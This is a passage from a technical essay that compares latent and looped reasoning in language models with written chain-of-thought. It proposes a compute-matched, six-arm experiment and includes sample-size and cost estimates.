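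The collapse at three passes probably comes from the unusual way LoopCoder saves time. It runs the second pass on one token alongside the first pass on the next, so each token must receive its neighbor's result from the previous pass instead of its own. Yang and colleagues argue that every extra loop repeats this mismatch, while the benefit shrinks after the second pass. Their measurements support this only partly. In the four-pass model, the change in predicted probabilities was 1.75 at the second pass, 1.32 at the third and 1.58 at the fourth, so it fell only modestly after the second pass. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise at the fourth pass to the model preparing its output. Ouro, which loops in the ordinary way, kept improving up to three or four passes, so the best number of passes for LoopCoder may not apply to other looped models.

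### Is the combined gain larger than the sum?

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the two-pass model to write out its reasoning, which improved its results substantially even though it already had the second pass. Its score rose from 35.4% to 62.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 86.9% to 93.5% on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code. On three other programming benchmarks it gained 2.7 to 3.9 points.

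Checking their stronger claim, that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones, takes four scores on LiveCodeBench.

| LiveCodeBench, % | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 27.4 | not reported |
| 2 passes | 35.4 | 62.3 |

Let *x* be the missing score. Looping and writing together add 62.3 − 27.4 = 34.9 points. Looping alone adds 8.0, and writing alone adds *x* − 27.4. The combined gain is therefore larger than the sum only if

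34.9 > 8.0 + (*x* − 27.4), or *x* < 54.3.

Yang and colleagues state that written reasoning did not improve the one-pass model on these tasks. If so, *x* is at most about 27 and the claim is true by a wide margin. But readers can't check the statement without the score, and it is surprising because written reasoning added 26 points on GSM8K even for the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter model that gains nothing from written reasoning may have been poorly trained to reason in text, which would make the loop look more important than it is.

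### Substitutes and complements

nostalgebraist's question of whether latent steps replace written ones or make them more useful turns out to have a mixed answer. For a problem of fixed difficulty, looping can replace some text. The written reasoning of the Thinking Machines research model became shorter with more passes, and Astra's shorter reasoning at equal accuracy may be partly an example of the same effect. On harder problems, the two look more like complements, as LoopCoder's large gains from writing and TaH2's growing lead over an ordinary model suggest.

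Astral Codex Ten notes that developers with a fixed compute budget have to balance the computation per token against the number of tokens. The developers of Nanbeige4.2, Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4 have at most doubled the number of layer applications and rely on written reasoning for the rest. They haven't published evidence that this is the best balance, but none of them has chosen to use many loops and little written reasoning.

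"Frontier text reasoning" can also include latent computation. GLM-5.4 reasons in text and loops over more than a third of its layers, and Astra probably loops too. If it does, a purely latent method that lost to Astra would have lost to a hybrid of latent and text reasoning, and Astra's better results than older models couldn't be attributed to written reasoning alone. Outsiders can't tell how much of a closed model's computation between two written words comes from a loop.

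## Designing a fair comparison at larger scale

HybridAgent and TaH2 come closest to testing latent computation fairly against trained text reasoning, but neither result shows that latent methods can compete with frontier text models. HybridAgent's text baselines could take at most 4,096 steps on mathematics problems, and TaH2 used more training compute than the ordinary model it outperformed. A convincing experiment would compare six arms, match their compute in training and at inference, and repeat the comparison at four model sizes. It would cost roughly $5 million to $8 million at late-2026 prices, or less than half that without the largest models.

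The researchers would first have to define "compete." One reasonable definition is that the latent method scores no more than two percentage points below text reasoning at every compute budget in a stated range, including the budget at which text reasoning does best. To show this, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would have to rule out a deficit of more than two points. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, because small or noisy tests often miss real differences.

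### Six arms

Five of the arms share a backbone, and the sixth uses a larger model from the same family.

| Arm | What the model does before it answers | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text | writes its reasoning, at several length limits | the standard the latent method has to meet |
| Latent | takes latent steps only | whether latent steps can replace text |
| Mixed | writes some reasoning and takes some latent steps | whether the two work better together |
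| Direct | nothing, after the latent arm's curriculum | how much the training alone contributes |
| Pause tokens | processes as many extra positions as the latent arm | how much the extra positions contribute |
| Larger ordinary model | writes a shorter chain for the same FLOPs | whether a bigger transformer is a better use of compute |

The text arm needs the most care, since weak text baselines explain many of latent reasoning's earlier wins. It should be trained by reinforcement learning with long outputs and score about as well as the best released text model of its size. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with output limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The longer limit slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Training the text arm only on short outputs would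 therefore artificially limit its final score.

The direct and pause-token arms take little compute and are essential, since on ProsQA they came within two points of Coconut. But the pause-token arm doesn't match the latent arm's sequential depth. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* distinguishes two hypotheses: that reasoning gains come from serial computation in general, and that they depend on what the internal states represent. Swapping latent vectors between problems helps test which is right, because it keeps the number of steps the same and changes only their content.

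The researchers should score the swap by accuracy, not just by how many answers change. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) requires a latent thought to help produce the correct answer "rather than merely changing it". Coconut failed that requirement in the MMLU swap test, because the swap changed some of its answers but did not lower its overall accuracy.

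Testing whether latent and written reasoning strengthen each other requires four scores, one each from the direct, text, latent and mixed arms. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that they do, but leaves out one of these scores. It attributes the effect to text dividing a problem into steps while the loop refines the representation behind each step. If the mixed arm scored higher than the text arm and the latent arm scored lower, the result would support adding latent steps to text reasoning but not replacing text reasoning with them.

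Including a larger ordinary model in the comparison directly addresses nostalgebraist's objection. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, Ouro-2.6B used as many FLOPs per token as an ordinary model with about 10.5 billion parameters would, but the paper doesn't include such a model.

### Reinforcement learning for latent steps

If the text arm is trained with reinforcement learning, the latent arm should be too. This is harder to arrange because GRPO needs varied attempts to compare and probabilities to adjust, and Coconut-style latent steps provide neither. According to *SLPO* (2026), existing workarounds rely on token distributions, mixtures of embeddings or special latent components. They don't work for a model that only feeds its hidden state back as its next input.

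Random noise makes the latent attempts differ, but *Latent-GRPO* (2026) found that applying GRPO directly to latent reasoning is unstable. The paper attributes this to exploration that leaves the range of vectors the model can use, a training mismatch caused by the noise, and attempts to fit several correct latent paths at once. With a fix for each problem, training was stable and produced much shorter chains than GRPO on text. The latent arm would need similar fixes, because GRPO with default settings would probably make latent reasoning look worse than it is.

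HybridAgent's training recipe is more practical than Coconut's for long latent reasoning. Zou and colleagues replay recorded latent vectors, so each update can process a whole attempt in parallel. To train Coconut, Hao and colleagues need a separate forward pass for every latent step, which would be impractically slow at 4,000 steps.

### Matching training compute

The five arms that share a backbone used the same pretraining compute, so the researchers only need to match compute in the later stages. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of training data for models that read images, likewise applies the 6*N* rule only to training tokens from the stage under study. The larger ordinary model took more compute to pretrain, and the researchers should report that compute separately.

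In reinforcement learning, a model generates each token for about 2*N* FLOPs and then learns from it for about 6*N*, or 8*N* in total. If an 8-billion-parameter text model writes 4,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt takes

8 × (8 × 10⁹) × 4,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

An attempt with 400 latent steps takes a tenth of the compute of a chain-of-thought attempt, so the latent method gets ten times as many attempts for the same training FLOPs. Giving both methods the same number of attempts would take away one of the latent method's advantages.

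The supervised stages also need to match. If the latent arm gets a curriculum on top of ordinary CoT training, as Coconut did on GSM8K, the text arm should get the same number of extra FLOPs. Researchers should try using some of those FLOPs for a curriculum that hides early steps, because this also improved the written reasoning of Hao and colleagues' model.

Even when two methods use the same FLOPs, the latent one may take many more GPU-hours, because latent steps that have to run one after another can leave a chip mostly idle. FLOPs are the better basis for the main comparison because software improvements can reduce idle time, but a developer choosing a method today would also want to know the GPU-hours.

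### What one inference budget buys

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning. By the 2*N* rule, this takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

The other arms can use the same budget as follows.

| Arm | What 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs buys |
|---|---|
| Text, 8B | one chain of 4,000 tokens, or ten of 400 |
| Latent, 8B | one chain of 4,000 latent steps, or ten of 400 |
| Mixed, 8B | for example, 2,000 tokens and 2,000 latent steps |
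| Direct, 8B | 400 answers of ten tokens each |
| Pause tokens, 8B | one answer after 4,000 pause positions |
| Ordinary model, 32B | one chain of 1,000 tokens |

A latent method that needs only 400 steps saves 90% of the generation compute, but researchers could instead use all of it to generate ten answers and take a majority vote. They could do the same for text reasoning with shorter chains, so both arms should have this option. They must fix the voting rule in advance and count the compute of any model that helps pick an answer. They can't count a question as solved just because one of the ten answers is right.

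Counting the compute used to read the question changes the totals slightly. A 200-token question adds 3.2 × 10¹² FLOPs for the 8B model and 1.28 × 10¹³ for the 32B model. When both totals include reading, the larger model can use only 850 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000. If a model generates ten answers to the same question, it can read the question once for all ten.

The 2*N* rule leaves out the compute for attention, which becomes significant for long chains. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common shape at this size, attention adds less than 1% to the compute for a 400-token chain, about 7% at 4,000 tokens and about 50% at 32,000. The final compute totals should therefore include it.

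Counting steps or model calls can greatly understate the compute some latent methods use. Ouali and colleagues' method, FLaRe, starts with eight vectors of random noise and refines them together over 20 steps. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, it reaches 97% of written CoT's accuracy in a quarter of the time. But 20 steps on eight vectors make 160 token passes, or 320 if each step also needs a pass without the question, as FLaRe's guidance technique normally requires. Written solutions to these problems average about 25 tokens as equations and 60 to 70 as sentences. By the 2*N* rule, FLaRe would use between two and 13 times as many FLOPs as written CoT, even though it finishes sooner.

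*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of puzzle solvers that also refine their answers repeatedly, has a good procedure for measuring compute. The study measures the FLOPs of one forward pass, then multiplies by the number of passes the model actually makes. It switches off the fused attention code during measurement because the FLOP counter would otherwise miss some of the multiplications.

### Curves instead of single points

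Which method wins can depend on the inference budget. A latent method that levels off early may beat chain-of-thought at 500 steps and lose badly at 8,000. Researchers should therefore run each arm at about six inference budgets, each double the last, and plot accuracy against FLOPs. The *Flow Reasoning Models* study presents its results this way instead of reducing each method to one ratio. Developers can then see which method is better at the budget that matters for their product.

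Training compute needs a curve too. Khatri and colleagues describe a model's score *R* after *C* units of reinforcement-learning compute as

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 20%, with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 61% and a midpoint of 3,000. The first leads 36% to 30% after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 55% to 50% after 16,000.

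Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that looked better at small compute budgets were worse at large ones. They could closely predict the second half of a training run, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours, by fitting a curve to the first half.

The fitted ceilings are less reliable than the predictions within a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, and both matched the observed training well. A ceiling estimated from such data may partly reflect the formula the researchers chose.

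### Tasks that favor latent computation

A fair test should include problems that suit each method, and theory gives some guidance on which those are. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato represent a problem as a graph of small calculations, some of which depend on the results of others. The graph's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence in which each calculation depends on the one before.

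A written chain can work through the graph one calculation at a time, taking more steps as the graph gets larger, while latent computation can do all the calculations at one level together, so its steps increase only with the graph's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds if all the additions in a round are done at once.

For an input of length *n*, the complexity class TCᵏ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve in about (log *n*)ᵏ rounds. Xu and Sato prove that latent computation with (log *n*)ᵏ steps can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while written CoT with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If TCᵏ contains more problems than TCᵏ⁻¹, as complexity theorists generally expect, latent computation is strictly more powerful when both methods get only (log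 *n*)ᵏ steps.

The proof lets the latent model become wider as the problem grows, which a fixed 8-billion-parameter backbone can't do. It also counts steps rather than FLOPs. Xu and Sato defend this by pointing to latency, because loops make good use of parallel hardware. But in one of their own experiments, the choice of measure changes which method looks more efficient. The task is to combine 64 elements of a mathematical group, such as successive shuffles of a few objects. A looped model solved it with six loops, while written CoT needed 32 steps. However, six loops over 64 tokens take 384 token passes, while reading 64 tokens and writing 32 takes 96. If the models are the same size, written CoT uses about a quarter of the FLOPs.

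Graph connectivity and nested arithmetic would be good tasks for the larger experiment. In Xu and Sato's tests, models solved 99.4% of the arithmetic problems with four loops, but only 82.5% even with 64 written steps. The larger experiment could show whether that advantage holds for a pretrained model when both methods use equal FLOPs.

### Tasks that favor writing

Xu and Sato also prove that CoT has an advantage on problems that call for random sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. The formula "(a and b) or (c and not a)", for example, is true for four of the eight ways to set its three variables. A formula with 100 variables has too many settings to check, but a program can estimate the number of solutions from well-chosen random samples. A model that samples its written tokens can carry out such a procedure, while one whose latent steps are deterministic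 can't, because it does the same thing every time.

The theorem assumes that some counting problems have a fast randomized approximation but no fast deterministic one. Under that assumption, CoT with a polynomial number of steps can approximate some counts that deterministic latent thought cannot. The same holds for drawing samples evenly from a set of solutions. When Xu and Sato had models generate random valid colorings of a graph, the looped model repeatedly produced a small subset of them, while CoT sampled them more evenly.

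The theorem does not cover latent methods that sample their vectors, such as CoLaR and FLaRe. Including one of these alongside a deterministic method would help test whether the theorem identifies the real obstacle. If it does, the sampling method should do better on these tasks.

In a comment under Arike's review, nostalgebraist points out that a recurrent state has a fixed size, whereas a written chain grows with the problem, and argues that recurrent models should therefore eventually have trouble when they must "compute N intermediate results and then do some aggregation over the whole collection".

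A KV cache has much more capacity than a single hidden state. In the 8B model described above, one hidden state has 4,096 numbers, while the KV cache with ordinary attention stores 262,144 numbers for each token, or about a billion for a chain of 4,000 tokens. Many current models store less because they share keys and values between attention heads, but their caches are still far larger than one hidden state.

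This argument applies less to some latent methods than to others. Continuous thoughts also leave entries in the KV cache, so a Coconut-style model that took 4,000 latent steps could attend to 4,000 latent positions. The limitation is serious for a model that uses six latent steps for every problem, or that repeatedly updates the state at a single position.

A test could list N customer orders, give several discount rules, and ask which two final prices add up to a certain total. The model can't discard any price until it has seen the others. At about 20 tokens per order, a text model would need 4,000 tokens for 200 orders, which matches the budget in the worked example. The researchers could vary N from 10 to 1,000, with larger budgets for the largest values, and find the N at which each arm starts to fail. If nostalgebraist is right, latent methods with a fixed number of steps should fail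 first, while those that take more steps for more orders should keep working at larger N.

### Problems that text reasoners still fail

The tests also need problems that the best text models cannot yet solve reliably. On ARC-AGI-1, where several frontier models score 98.5%, a latent method could come within two points of them without showing that it can handle harder reasoning. New competition problems, research-level mathematics and long programming tasks leave more room for methods to differ, if the problems were published after the backbone's training cutoff. Generated puzzles are also useful because researchers can make them larger until every arm of the comparison fails.

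If researchers kept only questions that the text arm had failed, an equally good latent arm would look better on them, because the questions were not selected for its failures. Researchers should instead choose questions by puzzle size or source, or filter them with a separate model before training any of the arms.

Most questions should be open-ended, since two-choice questions let Coconut use shortcuts. Some should come in pairs that differ by one small edit, which changes the right answer. A model that reasons through the problem should get both versions right.

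### Holding out the largest model

A result at 8 billion parameters alone is not enough, because the ranking of looped and ordinary models has reversed between small and large sizes. Four models from one family, with about 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, would cover a 64-fold range. *SMELT* is a good precedent because it uses four sizes and fits separate scaling laws for looped and ordinary models.

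The researchers would fit the trend on the three smaller sizes and publish a prediction for the 32B model before training it. This guards against choosing a formula after seeing all the results. Many different curves can fit three points, and the 32B result would test whether the chosen curve holds at a larger size.

The results for CODI plus SIM-CoT illustrate the method. The gap to written CoT was 0.1 points on GPT-2, 2.3 on the 1B Llama and 9.2 on the 3B Llama. A straight line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts a gap of about 10 points at 8 billion parameters. The measured gap was 7.6 points, so the gap narrowed from 3B to 8B instead of widening.

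Each latent model except the largest can be compared with a larger text model from the same set. The 8B text model, limited to a quarter as many tokens, matches the 2B latent model's inference compute, and the 32B text model does the same for the 8B latent model. Training the larger model takes about four times the FLOPs, so a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through would roughly match the smaller model's training compute too.

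### How many questions and how many runs

Chance affects the scores through the choice of questions, the randomness in a model's answers and the randomness in training. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to deal with the first two. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap δ, it comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²,

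where *V* is the variance of the difference between two arms on one question. Near 50% accuracy, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the arms answer different questions, the two variances add up to 0.5, and detecting a two-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 9,800 questions per arm. Showing that the latent arm is no more than two points worse takes the same number, if the two arms are in fact equally good.

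Giving both arms the same questions roughly halves *V*, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses many thousands of model comparisons to derive the rule of thumb that the variance of the paired difference is about equal to one model's own variance. Averaging several answers to each question reduces *V* further. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers, so the choice of questions typically accounted for less than a fifth of the total variance.

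| Test for a two-point gap near 50% accuracy | *V* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 0.50 | 9,800 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| Same questions, eight answers each | 0.075 | about 1,500 |

The last row requires more answers in total but far fewer questions, which is useful when hard new problems are scarce. By the same formula, a paired test with one answer per question and accuracy near 50% can reliably detect a gap of at least about 6 points on MATH-500, but the gap must be at least about 26 points on the 30 AIME problems from a single year.

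Puzzles generated from the same template are not independent, so the researchers should cluster their standard errors by template. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

More test questions can't remove the randomness in training. Khatri and colleagues ran their best recipe three times and estimated a margin of error of about two points on the final score. If the standard deviation between runs is *s*, detecting a gap of δ takes about 2 × 7.84 × *s*²/δ² runs per arm. For a two-point gap, that is four runs per arm if *s* is one point and 16 if it is two points, even with unlimited questions.

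Three runs per arm is a reasonable compromise. Depending on *s*, the smallest detectable gap is 2.3 to 4.6 points at any one model size and 1.3 to 2.6 points for the average over the three smaller sizes. The two-point standard would therefore be realistic for the average but probably not for each size separately.

### Equal tuning effort

A single setting can matter more than the choice between text and latent reasoning. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling of their text model from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using higher numerical precision in the output layer. Latent methods are at least as sensitive. When Ouali and colleagues reduced the number of latent vectors in FLaRe from 32 to eight, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.4% to 47.1%. The 32-vector version stored the written solutions more exactly, so tuning for exact storage would have led to the less accurate model.

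Each arm should get the same number of trial runs and the same compute for tuning. It would be fairest for supporters of each method to tune their own arm, with the final test questions hidden until everyone has finished. Researchers should also publish the failed trials, so readers can see how much each method depends on its settings.

### Does a text-pretrained backbone handicap latent reasoning?

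Supporters of latent reasoning could object that the experiment is unfair because the shared backbone learned from text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a review of reasons for and against expecting models to reason in vectors, notes that the internet contains vast amounts of reasoning in words but nothing comparable in continuous vectors. The latent arm therefore has to learn a new way to reason during a short final stage, while the text arm improves a skill it already has.

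A text-pretrained model can still benefit from latent steps, even though the handicap is probably real. *INTACT* (2026) left the backbone's weights unchanged and trained a small encoder, whose output replaces some early written steps. Accuracy rose on four backbones, and the models wrote less. An encoder trained on mathematics, science and code also helped with commonsense questions. But models using INTACT still write out much of their reasoning, so the results are evidence for the mixed arm and provide little evidence about replacing text altogether.

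A comparison meant for developers who already have a text-pretrained model should include the handicap that text pretraining gives latent reasoning, because those developers would face it too. Testing whether latent reasoning would win if models learned it from the beginning requires a separate experiment with equal pretraining compute. Training an 8B model on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ FLOPs. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40% of its peak, the run takes roughly 67,000 GPU-hours and costs about $300,000 at $4.50 an hour.

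The latent version would take longer to train because it could not process all positions of a text in parallel. *13 Arguments* adds that developers rarely train a model for more than about six months, so a slower model sees less data. An experiment that matched only FLOPs would miss this disadvantage, though better training methods might reduce it.

### Early papers need only show promise

The first paper on a method need not meet this standard. Hao and colleagues tested an unfamiliar idea on GPT-2, and requiring a 32-billion-parameter comparison would have kept useful work from appearing. The standard applies to the claim that latent methods compete with frontier text reasoning, and smaller claims need less evidence. FLaRe, for example, properly limits its claim, reporting 97% of written CoT's accuracy at a quarter of the latency for a small model on arithmetic.

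Several of the controls are practical even in small studies. On GPT-2, a same-curriculum model without latent steps, a pause-token control and a text model trained to be terse take days of computing at most. Counting FLOPs and running a paired test take almost no computing. Hao and colleagues included the first two controls in their original paper.

### What it would cost and who could pay

Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPU-hours for each of their main 8B runs. The estimate below assumes that GPU-hours grow in proportion to model size. It includes three runs for each of the five trained arms at the smaller sizes, and three runs for the text, latent and mixed arms at 32B. The larger ordinary model adds no GPU-hours because it reuses text runs. Tuning consists of 12 short trials for each arm at 2B.

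| Part of the experiment | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 2B | 4,000 | 15 | 60,000 |
| 8B | 16,000 | 15 | 240,000 |
| 32B | 64,000 | 9 | 576,000 |
| Tuning | 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 |
| All | | | 951,000 |

The B200 is the closest chip with published rental prices. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, put market rates at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its list price to $8.50 from October 1. The experiment would cost $5.2 million at $5.50 an hour and $8.1 million at $8.50. Salaries and failed runs would add to this, as would idle chips if latent training ran slowly. Answering the test questions would cost very little by comparison.

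Few universities could pay that much. But the 32B runs account for 60% of the total, and a smaller experiment could omit them and use 0.5B, 1B and 2B models to predict the result at 8B. It would take about 405,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.2 million to $3.4 million. Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, used about as many GPU-hours for their study. A test at 8B alone, with runs of 4,000 GPU-hours each, would take only 60,000 GPU-hours and cost $330,000 to $510,000, but it could favor a method that learns quickly and then levels off.

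None of these versions would reach the scale of frontier models. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, on older chips, and Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased such training more than tenfold between o1 and o3. For comparisons at that scale, outsiders will have to depend on the companies that train the models. Z.ai has already run a controlled comparison of looping at 30 billion parameters, and publishing its full results would cost almost nothing.
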